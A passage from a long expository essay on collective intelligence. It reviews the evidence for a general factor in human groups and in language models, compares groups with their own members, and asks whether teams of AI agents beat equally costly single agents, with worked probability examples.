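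They also argued that two features of the data may have inflated the correlations. Each group is made up of people with their own abilities, as in the summing example, and some groups may not have been trying. A few groups that made little effort would be enough to inflate the correlations. Suppose five tasks have nothing in common, but one group in ten makes little effort and scores two standard deviations lower on all of them, where a standard deviation is roughly the usual distance between a group's score and the average. The correlation between any two tasks would then be about 0.26, and the first factor would account for 41 per cent of the variation, close to the published results.

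Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not support this explanation. Motivation did not predict *c* in the 2010 experiments, which gives their reply some support. It is also debatable whether effort should count as a distortion, since getting members to try is part of what makes a group effective, although it would be odd to call that intelligence.

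### Replications and rival models

*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed the research up to November 2019, which covered 19 samples and 1,359 groups. Of the 171 correlations between group tasks that the review could examine, 163 were positive. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced a general factor in every attempt, but all independent attempts had partly or wholly failed. Bates and Gupta's experiments count as a partial failure because the factor appeared but IQ explained most of it.

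*Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017) describes a complete failure to replicate the general factor in online groups. The groups brainstormed, decided among alternatives, negotiated, and did a more complex task that combined all three. The review by Rowe and colleagues reports that the first factor explained 42 per cent of the variance in three of these tasks, close to the 43 per cent that Woolley and colleagues found with five tasks. However, three unrelated tasks would already give 33 per cent. By the formula used for the animal studies, 42 per cent on three tasks corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.13, while 43 per cent on five tasks corresponds to 0.29. The failure may be due as much to the tasks as to the groups, since there was little evidence that these tasks measured anything reliably.

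A factor is more useful if it predicts performance on tasks outside the test. Rowe and colleagues calculated an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on nine such tasks, including student presentations and an online battle game, which means *c* accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation. All but one of the samples came from Woolley's team. *c* seems a better predictor than members' IQ, which had an average correlation of 0.06 with the outside tasks in the studies that also tested it, but three earlier reviews of the wider research on teams had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' IQ and group performance, slightly above the average for *c*. About 80 per cent of the samples were too small to detect correlations of this size reliably, which may explain some of the conflicting results.

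The number of factors is also in dispute. Rowe and colleagues found that two factors described the scores of their 29 groups better than one. One factor covered puzzles, brainstorming, and memory and attention, and the other covered two vocabulary tests. This resembles the distinction that many psychologists draw in individuals between fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, or acquired knowledge. The average correlation between the five tasks was 0.26, much the same as in Woolley and colleagues' first experiment, so the disagreement is less about how strongly group tasks correlate than about how to interpret the correlations. Twenty-nine groups are too few to choose confidently between the one-factor and two-factor models, particularly as neither fitted well by the usual standards.

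In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) reanalysed the 22 pooled studies and found that a hierarchical model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning explained the data better than other plausible models. Its advantage was greatest in groups whose members had had time to get used to one another. This does not contradict the 2010 result, since narrower factors can sit beneath a general one, as they do in people and apparently in dogs. But a single score leaves out important differences, since a group could be good at reasoning and bad at keeping track of what its members know.

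Rowe and colleagues also cite evidence that a single factor appears only for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles and numerical problems. Several factors were needed to explain performance on planning, creative work and tasks that involve conflict. If this holds up, the common factor is weakest in the kind of work for which organisations most often form teams.

These studies make it likely that human groups that do well on one short laboratory task do somewhat better on others. There is much weaker evidence, largely from one team, that this consistency is a property of the group and not mainly of the people in it. The findings about conversation and reading emotions also need independent support. Neither factor was significantly related to group scores in Rowe and colleagues' experiment, though the sample was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a relationship.

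### Common factors across single language models

Single language models have a stronger common factor than people do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found that one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in 591 models' scores on 12 benchmarks. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because the benchmarks mostly seemed to measure acquired knowledge. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a figure of 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science.

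Much of the correlation between models' scores on different benchmarks comes from progress over time. Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, as older children outscore younger ones in every school subject, which is why Spearman adjusted his marks for age. When Krakauer removed the trend, the first factor's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent. The remaining share could reflect a common ability, but it could also arise because the models learned from overlapping text and their developers worked to improve scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

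Krakauer thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The later figure is based on only four models, so it is at best weak evidence of a decline.

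His other evidence for specialisation is partly a product of the arithmetic. After he subtracted the common factor from the scores, the remaining correlations between benchmarks averaged −0.24, which he interprets as evidence of trade-offs beneath the general factor. But when all five benchmarks contribute about equally to the factor, as they did here, each model's remainders must sum to roughly zero. A model with a surplus on one benchmark must therefore have a deficit on others, and the average correlation will be close to −0.25 whether or not there are real trade-offs. The pairs of benchmarks that remained positively correlated are more informative. These were competition mathematics with advanced science, and simple arithmetic problems with programming.

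### Groups of AI agents

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups*, looked for the same kind of factor in multi-agent systems. They built groups of three, five or eight agents from eight language models. In some groups every agent was connected to every other, in some all the others were connected only to one central agent, and in some the connections were random. Each agent first answered a question alone, then revised its answer after seeing those of the agents it was connected to. After two or three rounds, the group gave the most common answer or, for programs and sentences, the one most similar to the rest.

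The five tasks have broad names but are fairly narrow. "Commonsense" consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. "Games" requires naming a legal chess move, which need not be a good one. "Writing" requires fitting 20 to 30 given concepts into coherent sentences and is scored by the share of concepts included. The mathematics and coding tasks are standard benchmarks. The correlations across the 108 groups were as follows.

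| | Commonsense | Mathematics | Games | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.85 | | | |
| Games | 0.51 | 0.34 | | |
| Coding | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.52 | |
| Writing | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.53 |

The average correlation between tasks is 0.55 for Zhou and colleagues' groups of AI agents, about twice the 0.28 for Woolley and colleagues' human groups. The first factor accounts for 66.3 per cent of the variation in the AI groups' scores and the second for 18.7 per cent. A score calculated from any four tasks predicts the fifth, with correlations above 0.8 for three of the tasks and around 0.5 for the other two. Zhou and colleagues conclude that groups of AI agents have a collective intelligence factor like that of human groups. They put each group's score on a scale like IQ, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

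The group's score depended heavily on how the agents were connected. One group consisted of Qwen2.5-32B and four clearly weaker models. With Qwen2.5-32B at the centre, the group scored 108 after two rounds and 110 after three. With all five models connected to one another, it scored 97. With the worst choice of central agent, it scored 87. In another comparison, a group scored about 10 per cent higher than one whose members were stronger on average and cost 75 per cent more to run, because the cheaper group had its best model at the centre.

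This is probably because, with a strong model at the centre, the weaker agents see only its answer, and many of them adopt it before the vote. When everyone is connected, that answer competes with four others, several of which may share a mistake. Human groups did better when members talked about equally, but an AI group with one dominant member can do well if that member is the best. Five connected copies of Qwen2.5-32B did better still, scoring 114, so a good arrangement seems to have limited the damage from the weaker models without making them an advantage.

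Zhou and colleagues also measured the correlation, within each group, between agents' number of connections and their individual strength. In a statistical model of the groups' scores, this correlation had more than half of the total importance, compared with 37 per cent for the agents' average strength. They conclude that the way agents interact matters more than their individual abilities. This ranking deserves some caution, partly because the correlation is undefined when every agent has the same number of connections, as in 38 of the 108 groups. Anyone who uses this predictor has to give those groups a value by convention, and the choice affects how important the correlation appears to be. The correlation also largely measures whether the group relies on its strongest member.

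The factor may have some practical use. Zhou and colleagues modified two existing methods for designing networks of agents so that they favoured designs with a high predicted collective intelligence score. On tasks not used in the design, performance rose by 1.1 to 12.3 per cent, with an average of 4.6 per cent.

### Would the factor appear without interaction?

The summing argument is more damaging for the AI groups than for the human ones. Zhou and colleagues tested 54 set-ups, each once with two rounds and once with three. Sixteen of the set-ups consist of copies of a single model, and their scores range from 53, for three copies of GLM-4-9B, to 121, for five copies of Qwen2.5-72B, a spread of more than four standard deviations. Even if the copies had never exchanged a message, the groups built from a good model would have beaten those built from a poor one on nearly every task. Single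 models have a strong common factor of their own, so the groups would have shown it too.

Every group in the experiment had at least two rounds, so there is no comparison with the same agents voting on their initial answers. The results therefore do not separate the members' contribution to the 66.3 per cent from that of their interaction. Ilić and Gignac found almost the same share for single models. The match is partly a coincidence, because the benchmarks differ, but it shows that a factor of this size need not be explained by anything specific to groups.

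A better test would keep the members the same and vary only the connections between them. If arrangements that help with mathematics also help with coding and writing, the consistency must come from the arrangement. Zhou and colleagues partly did this by comparing different central agents. Results ranged widely, from 87 to 110 with the same five models, which shows that interaction does affect them. But the groups tended to do well on a task when the central agent was good at that task, so some of the consistency that seems to come from the arrangement may come from the central agent's general ability.

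The gap between AI groups (0.55) and human groups (0.28) is also less meaningful than it looks, because the studies differed in ways that could raise the AI figure even if AI groups were no more general than human ones. Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose models of very different strengths, and mixing very strong and very weak groups raises the correlations between tasks, as it did in the example of groups that were not trying. Woolley and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so their groups had fairly similar average abilities. A benchmark with many questions also gives a steadier score than one attempt at planning a shopping trip, and steadier scores correlate more strongly.

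Five tasks are too few to show that a factor is general. Commonsense, mathematics and coding correlate at about 0.85 with each other, and alone they would give a first factor that explains about 90 per cent of the variance. Games and writing correlate at 0.09 and would give about 55 per cent, when two unrelated tasks would give 50. The figure of 66.3 per cent therefore depends on the mixture of tasks, and would probably have been lower if Zhou and colleagues had included more tasks like writing and chess and fewer like examinations. In their own test of a one-factor model, one index of fit was high, but the data departed from a single factor by more than chance would be likely to produce (*p* < 0.001). The test also treats all 108 groups as independent, even though two- and three-round versions of the same group usually scored within a few points of each other.

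The eight models are also old. They all date from 2024 and include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. Zhou and colleagues picked tasks on which single models averaged between 40 and 81 per cent, to leave room for groups to differ. Current models would get nearly everything right on some of these tasks, and groups with identical scores produce no correlations. The factor could then disappear from the same five tasks even as the groups became far more capable. It is unknown whether it would reappear on harder tasks, or in groups that divide up a long project instead of voting on answers.

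### Consistency and superiority

Even a perfect common factor would not show that groups perform better than their members. Suppose three committees score 70, 60 and 50 on a puzzle and 60, 50 and 40 on an essay. The correlation between the tasks is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the variation. But the members of each committee argue so much that its best member, working alone, would have scored 20 points higher on both tasks.

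This is because a correlation depends only on how groups differ from one another. Adding 20 points to every group's score, or halving all the scores, leaves it unchanged. The average on Zhou and colleagues' scale is 100 by definition, so a group that scores 110 is better than most other groups in the experiment, but may be better or worse than its own strongest agent. A high *c* also does not show how wide a range of tasks a group can do, as the pocket calculator example showed for *g*.

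Groups might also lack a common factor even when working together is clearly worthwhile. For example, every group in a study could beat its best member on every task, while the groups that gain most at puzzles are no more likely than others to gain most at essays.

Woolley and colleagues define collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks, but they measure whether some groups are consistently better than others. To find out whether a group does better than its members would alone, we also need the members' individual scores on the same tasks. In their second experiment, 63 people attempted the architectural design task alone. The published result is that the more intelligent of these people tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.33, which doesn't show whether groups produced better designs than people working alone.

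## When does a group solve more than its members could alone?

*Group Performance and Leadership* (Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, 2012) uses an invented case to show that a group's result means little until we know what its members would have achieved separately. In a similar case, four people who can each pull 100 kg pull 105 kg together. The group has outperformed each member, but the four could have pulled a total of 400 kg by working separately. A group pulling a weight should be compared with the sum of its members' separate efforts, and a group solving a puzzle with the best answer that any member would have found alone.

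Members of a group can make more attempts at a problem, divide it up, pool what they know, and catch one another's mistakes. But they also have to spend time coordinating, and some may try less hard if nobody can tell who did what. Whether the gains outweigh these losses depends heavily on the task.

### How contributions combine

The psychologist Ivan Steiner worked out how a group's potential changes with its size. In *Models for inferring relationships between group size and potential group productivity* (1966), he began classifying tasks by how members' contributions combine.

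| Type of task | What determines the result | Example | What another member does to the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | The sum of the contributions | Pulling a weight | Raises it steadily |
| Compensatory | The average of the judgements | Guessing a temperature | Usually raises it, because errors partly cancel |
| Disjunctive | The one answer the group picks | Solving a puzzle | Raises it, but by less each time |
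| Conjunctive | The weakest member | Climbing on one rope | Lowers it |
| Discretionary | Whatever rule the group chooses | Judging a competition | Depends on the rule |

Adding people to a group improves its chance of solving a puzzle, because only one of them has to solve it. If each person has an independent 50 per cent chance, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>). With ten people it is 99.9 per cent, so an eleventh adds almost nothing. A climbing party is less likely to succeed as it grows if every member has to get up the mountain. If each climber has an independent 90 per cent chance of passing an overhang, the chance that everyone passes it is 73 per cent (0.9<sup>3</sup>) for a party of three and 12 per cent for a party of twenty. Climbers can reduce this problem by dividing the work, with the best going first to fix ropes for the others.

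Potential is what a group would achieve if it combined its members' separate abilities perfectly. Steiner called the shortfall process loss, and later researchers added a term for gains:

$$\text{actual performance} = \text{potential} - \text{process losses} + \text{process gains}$$

In Max Ringelmann's early pulling experiments, members of groups of eight worked at only 49 per cent of their average individual ability, according to a later summary that Ingham et al. (1974) cite. Eight people together therefore pulled about as much as four could separately. This may happen because people fail to pull at the same moment, or because they pull less hard when others are pulling too.

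Brainstorming is a well-studied case of process loss. Researchers count the ideas produced by a group talking together and by the same number of people writing alone in separate rooms, counting duplicate ideas only once. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that the talking groups hardly ever produce as many ideas as the people working alone, and that the groups' ideas are no better on average. The main reason groups produce fewer ideas is that only one person can speak at a time.

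Groups can also fail to use a correct answer that a member already has. In a 1954 study of three-man US Air Force crews, about a tenth of crews failed to adopt the correct answer when the pilot had solved the problem before the discussion, compared with a third when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had solved it. A group can reach its potential on a disjunctive task only if it recognises the right answer, which is much easier for an anagram than for a business plan.

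Groups can also clearly outperform people working alone. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, people played a game in which they could build a totem through a series of innovations. Only 18 per cent of people playing alone built one, compared with 87 per cent of people in groups of six who shared full information. Having more attempts explains part of this gap, because if six people play separately, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. But extra attempts don't explain the scores. The best of the 60 solo players scored 1,250, so if they were divided into ten sets of six, only one set would contain a score that high. In the groups, 70 per cent of people reached it. They must have built on one another's discoveries, although the game favoured this by rewarding long chains of innovations.

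### Ants and people with the same puzzle

Comparing a group with an individual is often impossible because they face different problems. For example, no task suits both a single neuron and a whole brain. Ants and people, unusually, carry loads both alone and together, so Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues (2025) gave both species the same puzzle in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*. The solver had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers connected by two narrow slits. The load gets through only by an indirect series of turns, because the obvious move of pushing the long end straight into the first slit does not work.

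The researchers built the maze in different sizes with the same proportions. According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), longhorn crazy ants, which are about 3 mm long, tried it alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. People tried it alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants* reports that the ants' load had spent a night in a bag of cat food. The ants therefore tried to take it to their nest, which lay beyond the second slit.

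Some human groups could talk freely, while others had to avoid speech and gestures and wore surgical masks and sunglasses to hide their faces. Like the ants, these silent groups could communicate only by pulling on the load, which they held by handles with force meters. Ants can also leave scent trails, but these would only have shown them the direction of the nest, which they already knew.

Very few single ants ever solved the puzzle, according to Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*, which quotes the paper at length. Small groups of ants eventually solved it about half the time, and large groups always did if they had enough tries. About 60 per cent of people working alone solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with about 17 per cent of silent groups of people and about 75 per cent of groups that could talk. The talking groups took much longer because they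 stopped to discuss their moves. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* describes their overall performance as similar to the average member's and below the best member's.

People did better than ants on average, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human groups, so press reports that ants outsmarted people are misleading. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants does. Surprisingly, ants did better in larger groups, while people who could talk improved little and people who could not talk did worse.

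The ants improved because a large group has a short-term memory that no single ant has. In the researchers' model, an ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls it towards the nest for about ten seconds, then mostly pulls in whatever direction the load is already moving. A newcomer can easily divert a load pulled by seven ants, so it wanders and gets stuck in dead ends, but a load pulled by 80 keeps its course. The load's direction preserves information about the group's recent movement. When the load hits a wall, it slides along until it reaches an opening, much as a person can get through some mazes by keeping one hand on the wall.

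*Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, another study of ants carrying loads, explains why group size matters so much. Each ant feels the combined pull of the others through the object they all hold, and this influence grows in proportion to their number. As the group gets larger, its movement changes from disordered to ordered.

People in the silent groups also followed the movement of the load, but this made them perform worse. A few people would start pulling, the load would move in the direction most of them favoured, and everyone else would quickly join in. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people chose the move they expected others to choose, which was usually the obvious one, and the obvious moves were mostly wrong. A person alone could think ahead and reject such a move, so the silent groups lost an ability that their members had and that individual ants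 lacked.

The ants' success rate does not prove that cooperation helped them, because a large group has more members who might succeed. If 3 per cent of single ants could solve the puzzle, there would be a 91 per cent chance that at least one of 80 ants, each with its own small load, would solve it. The load's longer, steadier movements are better evidence, because they come from the ants' effect on one another and separate attempts would not produce them.

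### When the facts are divided

Groups should be most useful when each member knows something the others don't. Psychologists test this with a hidden profile, in which researchers divide a set of facts among the members so that the full set favours one option but each member's share favours another. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good qualities, while B and C had four each.

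In some groups, every member read all the facts about A and B. In others, each member read all of A's bad qualities but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. They also read all of B's good qualities but only one of the bad ones. Most of these members therefore preferred B before the discussion, even though together they knew enough to choose A. When everyone had all the facts, 83 per cent of groups chose A, compared with only 24 per cent when the facts were divided. That was almost the same as the 25 per cent of individual members who had preferred A before the discussion.

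Later experiments have repeated the result many times. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012), Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members had all the facts. The groups also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of those only one person knew, a difference of about two standard deviations.

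Simple probability explains part of this. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact that only one of them knows has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 76 per cent (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>) for a fact they all know. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

These experiments show that groups often fail to combine what they know, but not how often this leads to wrong decisions in ordinary life. The researchers arranged the facts to mislead every member. In a hospital, a doctor and a nurse who have noticed different symptoms may well suspect the same disease. Discussion did help when students had read all the facts and so were not misled. Beforehand, 67 per cent of these students preferred A, and 83 per cent of their groups then chose A. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold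 Experts Back* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents on a student president task did at least as well as their average member but worse than their best.

### From one task to many

Few experiments compare groups with their own members, and those that do often use a single task. In *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (2014), 333 students ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. The groups scored 9.8 points higher than their average member, but only 0.01 points higher than their best. The 0.01-point figure is an average of widely varying results (standard deviation 9.6), so many groups clearly beat their best member and many fell well short. The group ranking was everyone's second attempt, so practice may account for some of the 9.8 points. By contrast, *Collective Cognition in Humans* found that groups outperformed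 their best members at reconstructing sentences.

*The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a group's advantage depends on the task. The researchers recruited 1,231 people, who worked alone or in groups of three or six on 20 varied tasks, each at three levels of complexity. They compared each group with the same number of people who had worked alone. Groups beat one of these individuals, picked at random, on 19 of the 20 tasks, but beat the best of them on only five. Depending on the task and conditions, groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60 per cent better.

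Groups did best when they could check whether an answer was right. They beat the best individual at constructing words from letters but not at writing advertisements. Both tasks take some creativity, but anyone can see that a word is valid, while people can argue about an advertisement indefinitely. Groups did particularly badly at moral reasoning. These results go against the common idea that a group's mix of perspectives helps most with ambiguous problems.

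Task complexity is a less reliable guide. CSSLab's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* describes an earlier experiment in which teams were more efficient than even the most efficient individual on complex tasks but not on simple ones. *Better together?* used a similar task, assigning students to rooms, and found that groups had the advantage when the task was simple. Hu and colleagues found that small groups' advantage over the average individual grew as room assignment became more complex, but that groups did worse relative to individuals as complexity increased in Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions.

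Comparing a group with its best member can be too strict a test, so beating the best individual on five tasks out of 20 may be a better result than it sounds. Suppose three people are equally able and their scores differ only by luck, so that nobody could know in advance which of them to rely on. The best of their three scores will on average be 0.85 standard deviations above their true level, and the best of six would be 1.27 above it. A group as able as these people would therefore usually seem worse than its "best member".

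The comparison can also be too lenient, because it measures several people against one. When asked to think of ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. Three people working separately could together produce up to three times as many, minus any duplicates. Hu and colleagues accept that such a group may not be worth assembling. Some of the five wins may therefore come from having more people rather than from interaction.

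No published experiment appears to have compared the same groups with their own members across many kinds of task. Hu and colleagues come closest, but each of their groups did only five of the 20 tasks and was compared with people outside the group. Their results show which tasks groups tend to do better on, but not whether any one group would do better on most of them. A direct test would need two equivalent versions of every task, one for people to do alone and one to do together. Half the people would have to start alone and the other half together, in case practice helped.

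*The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap* proposes measuring collective cognition by the hardest puzzle that a group of each size can solve. For ants moving the T-shaped load, this would show how capability grows with group size. It would not measure generality, because a colony that can move any load through any maze may have no other collective ability that a single ant lacks.

These experiments probably also miss the largest gains from working in a group. To compare a group with individuals, researchers need tasks that one person can finish alone, usually in a few minutes and without special training. That rules out work such as transplant surgery or building a power station.

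## Do teams of AI agents beat the same agents working separately?

Comparing a team with its own members is much easier with AI agents than with people, because researchers can run identical copies of a model alone or in a team, give every copy a fresh start, and record how much computation each one uses. But many experiments have compared a team with a single agent that did far less work, so the extra work alone could explain the team's better result.

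### Equal budgets

A language model's work is usually measured in tokens, the words or parts of words that it reads and writes. Four agents that debate a question for two rounds write eight answers. If they do better than one agent that answered once, the cause may be the debate or just the larger number of attempts.

In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose dividing a team's score by the best score a single agent can achieve with the same resources. Suppose a single agent scores 60 in one attempt and 75 with the team's resources, while the team scores 72. The team beats the single attempt by 12 points, but its ratio is 72/75, or 0.96, so the single agent made slightly better use of the same resources.

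Whether a team beats a single agent can depend on which tokens are counted. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Counting all tokens would mostly penalise a team for giving several members the same instructions, so the study counts only the tokens agents write, including their hidden reasoning and their messages to one another. This is reasonable, but it favours teams a little because reading also uses compute.

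He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, also count written tokens, and convert a team's total into the number of separate agents it would pay for. If one agent working alone writes 10,000 tokens and a team writes 60,000, the team has a budget of six agents. They then compare the team with three standards, each harder to beat than the last:

- one agent working alone
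- the majority vote of six agents working separately
- the pass@n of those six agents, which is the chance that at least one of them is correct.

No method that merely selects one of the separate answers can exceed pass@n. The method might be a vote, a comparison of how confident the agents are, or an expert judge who reads all their reasoning. It can pick a right answer only if some agent has given one. If each agent answers question *x* correctly with probability *p<sub>x</sub>*, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p<sub>x</sub>*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Averaging over the questions gives:

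$$\text{pass@}n = 1 - \text{average of } (1-p_x)^n$$

A team that exceeds this must have found right answers that none of the separate agents gave, so its members' messages must have done more than help it choose among existing answers.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Suppose five independent agents each have a 40 per cent chance of answering a two-option question correctly. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

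$$10(0.4)^3(0.6)^2 + 5(0.4)^4(0.6) + (0.4)^5 \approx 0.32$$

The vote is worse than a single agent, even though at least one agent is right with probability 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 92 per cent. A judge who knew that these agents were usually wrong could choose the less popular answer whenever they disagreed. The judge would then be right 62 per cent of the time, still well below 92 per cent.

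A high pass@n is not an achievement in itself, since five random guesses at a two-option question would include the right answer 97 per cent of the time. Pass@n is the highest score possible from choosing among the n answers, and it is very high on questions with few options.

Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority decisions between two options, explains why the vote behaves this way. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states it for an odd number of independent, equally reliable voters. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 if each voter is right more than half the time, and falls towards 0 if each is right less than half the time.

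| Number of agents | Majority, each right 40% of the time | Majority, each right 60% of the time | pass@n, each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 68% | 92% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Copies of one model learned the same things and tend to make the same mistakes, so they are not independent in the way the theorem requires. For example, a model that is right nine times in ten on 70 per cent of questions and one time in ten on the rest has an average accuracy of 66 per cent. Five independent voters with that accuracy on every question would reach 78 per cent by majority vote, but five copies of this model reach only 70 per cent, and a million copies would do no better. At least one of the five copies is right on 82 per cent of questions (their pass@n), so on some questions a copy has the right answer and the others outvote it.

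*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a correlated group is worth. With *n* voters and a correlation of γ between any two of them:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

If voters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. Using models from different companies does not always help much. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made predictions about share prices, and each was right about 60 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9 per cent of the time. It was right 59.9 per cent of the time, and the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Share prices are an extreme case, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar problem in panels of models that evaluate text, even after accounting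 for some items being harder for every judge.

### When messages help

He and colleagues tested three existing ways of organising a team on tasks where every agent could see the whole question. The agents either debated, posted to a shared message board, or worked on parts of the task assigned by a coordinator. The six sets of tasks included science questions, long documents, web research and software repair. None of the three methods beat an equally costly majority vote on any of the six sets.

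With a larger model of 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), teams of four agents debated difficult science questions and got 89.9 per cent right. About four separate agents would have used the same amount of compute, and their pass@n, the share of questions that at least one of them got right, was 94.8 per cent. The teams did not clearly beat even a single agent. Each agent already had all the evidence, so messages could add little except arguments, and confident agents sometimes persuaded a correct agent to change its answer.

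The results were very different when each agent had only some of the facts. He and colleagues used 65 decisions of the kind that mislead groups of people, where the facts everyone in the group knows point to the wrong option. The table shows the results for four agents using the 27-billion-parameter model.

| What the agents exchanged | Correct | Budget in separate agents | pass@n for that budget |
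|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, three rounds, with a hint that the facts were split | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| Only their own facts, word for word | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

Forwarding the facts beat pass@n by 31 percentage points and used the fewest resources of any method. Debate did worse because agents drew conclusions from the few facts they had, and other agents adopted those conclusions instead of asking for the missing facts.

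The separate agents never received most of the facts, so the team's win over pass@n is less impressive than it sounds. A single agent with all the facts and the same budget as the team got 94.2 per cent of the questions right, and the team got about one more right in every 65. The experiment shows that agents can pool what they know almost perfectly, but that a team adds very little when one agent can be given all the facts.

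He and colleagues also spread answers over more documents than one agent could read in full. When three agents divided up the documents and a fourth combined their findings, the team was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with a pass@n of 17 per cent for agents working separately. This is a much stronger case for teams, because no single agent of that kind could have done all the reading. Agents left to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and were right only 20 per cent of the time.

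Other comparisons with matched budgets are broadly consistent with this. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), teams scored between 57 and 81 per cent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, but between 2 and 15 per cent lower on software repair. The financial result may overstate the teams' advantage, because the study matched the maximum number of steps rather than the work done. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* points out that single agents in that study took 7.2 turns on average, while teams with a central coordinator took 27.7.

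*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on tasks with several linked steps when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than its sender had, and usually contains less, so each handover risks losing information. *PACE* (2026), a review of such comparisons, reports that teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average across 18 comparisons with matched numbers of steps. It found one exception, in which two kinds of team beat a majority vote by 1.3 and 2.7 points.

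### Teams that organise and train themselves

Agents can sometimes work out for themselves who should collect the facts. In a study by He and colleagues, each of four agents had the right to open one message but could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of runs with the 27-billion-parameter model, one agent collected enough rights to read everything, becoming a hub. Accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when agents could not transfer the right.

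A team that organised itself around a hub used as many tokens as 21 separate agents, whose pass@n was 80 per cent, and spent about two thirds of them on negotiating and waiting. Teams without the reading limit had reached 96 per cent with less than a third of the tokens, so the hubs were partly making up for a limit that the researchers had imposed. Other models rarely formed hubs. In the five others tested, including one with about 120 billion parameters, allowing transfers changed accuracy by less than four points. Telling the agents in advance how to form a hub worked better, reaching 88 per cent with about as many tokens as nine separate agents.

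A team can also improve by training on its own messages. He et al. had agents with a 9-billion-parameter model discuss problems whose facts were split among them, kept the opening messages that stated all of the sender's facts, and trained the model on them. They then repeated the process with the improved model, keeping the shortest acceptable messages. The original team scored 25 points below the pass@n of untrained agents. The team scored 3 points below that baseline after the first round of training and 16 points above it after the second. A control model given the same second round, but with messages from the original model, stayed 3 points below.

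The agents mostly learned to share their facts fully and briefly. In one version of the experiment, the first round of training improved the team but did not make the agents more accurate when they worked alone. With the larger model, the second generation was no more accurate than the first but used about a third fewer tokens.

In longer runs on a planning task, the team's success rate rose from 61 to 94 per cent in two generations, but only to 95 per cent in the next two. The success rate of a single agent's final plan also rose over the four generations, from 42 to 77 per cent. The team never did better than the best of its members' plans, and some of the improvement may have come from shorter reasoning, since fewer attempts ran out of space. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the score rose from 0 to about 4.1 out of 25 in three generations, and to about 4.5 after six. No person labelled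 the answers in these two tasks, but the teams still relied on outside checks, because the training examples were selected using a plan simulator or the game's score.

### Two million agents on one website

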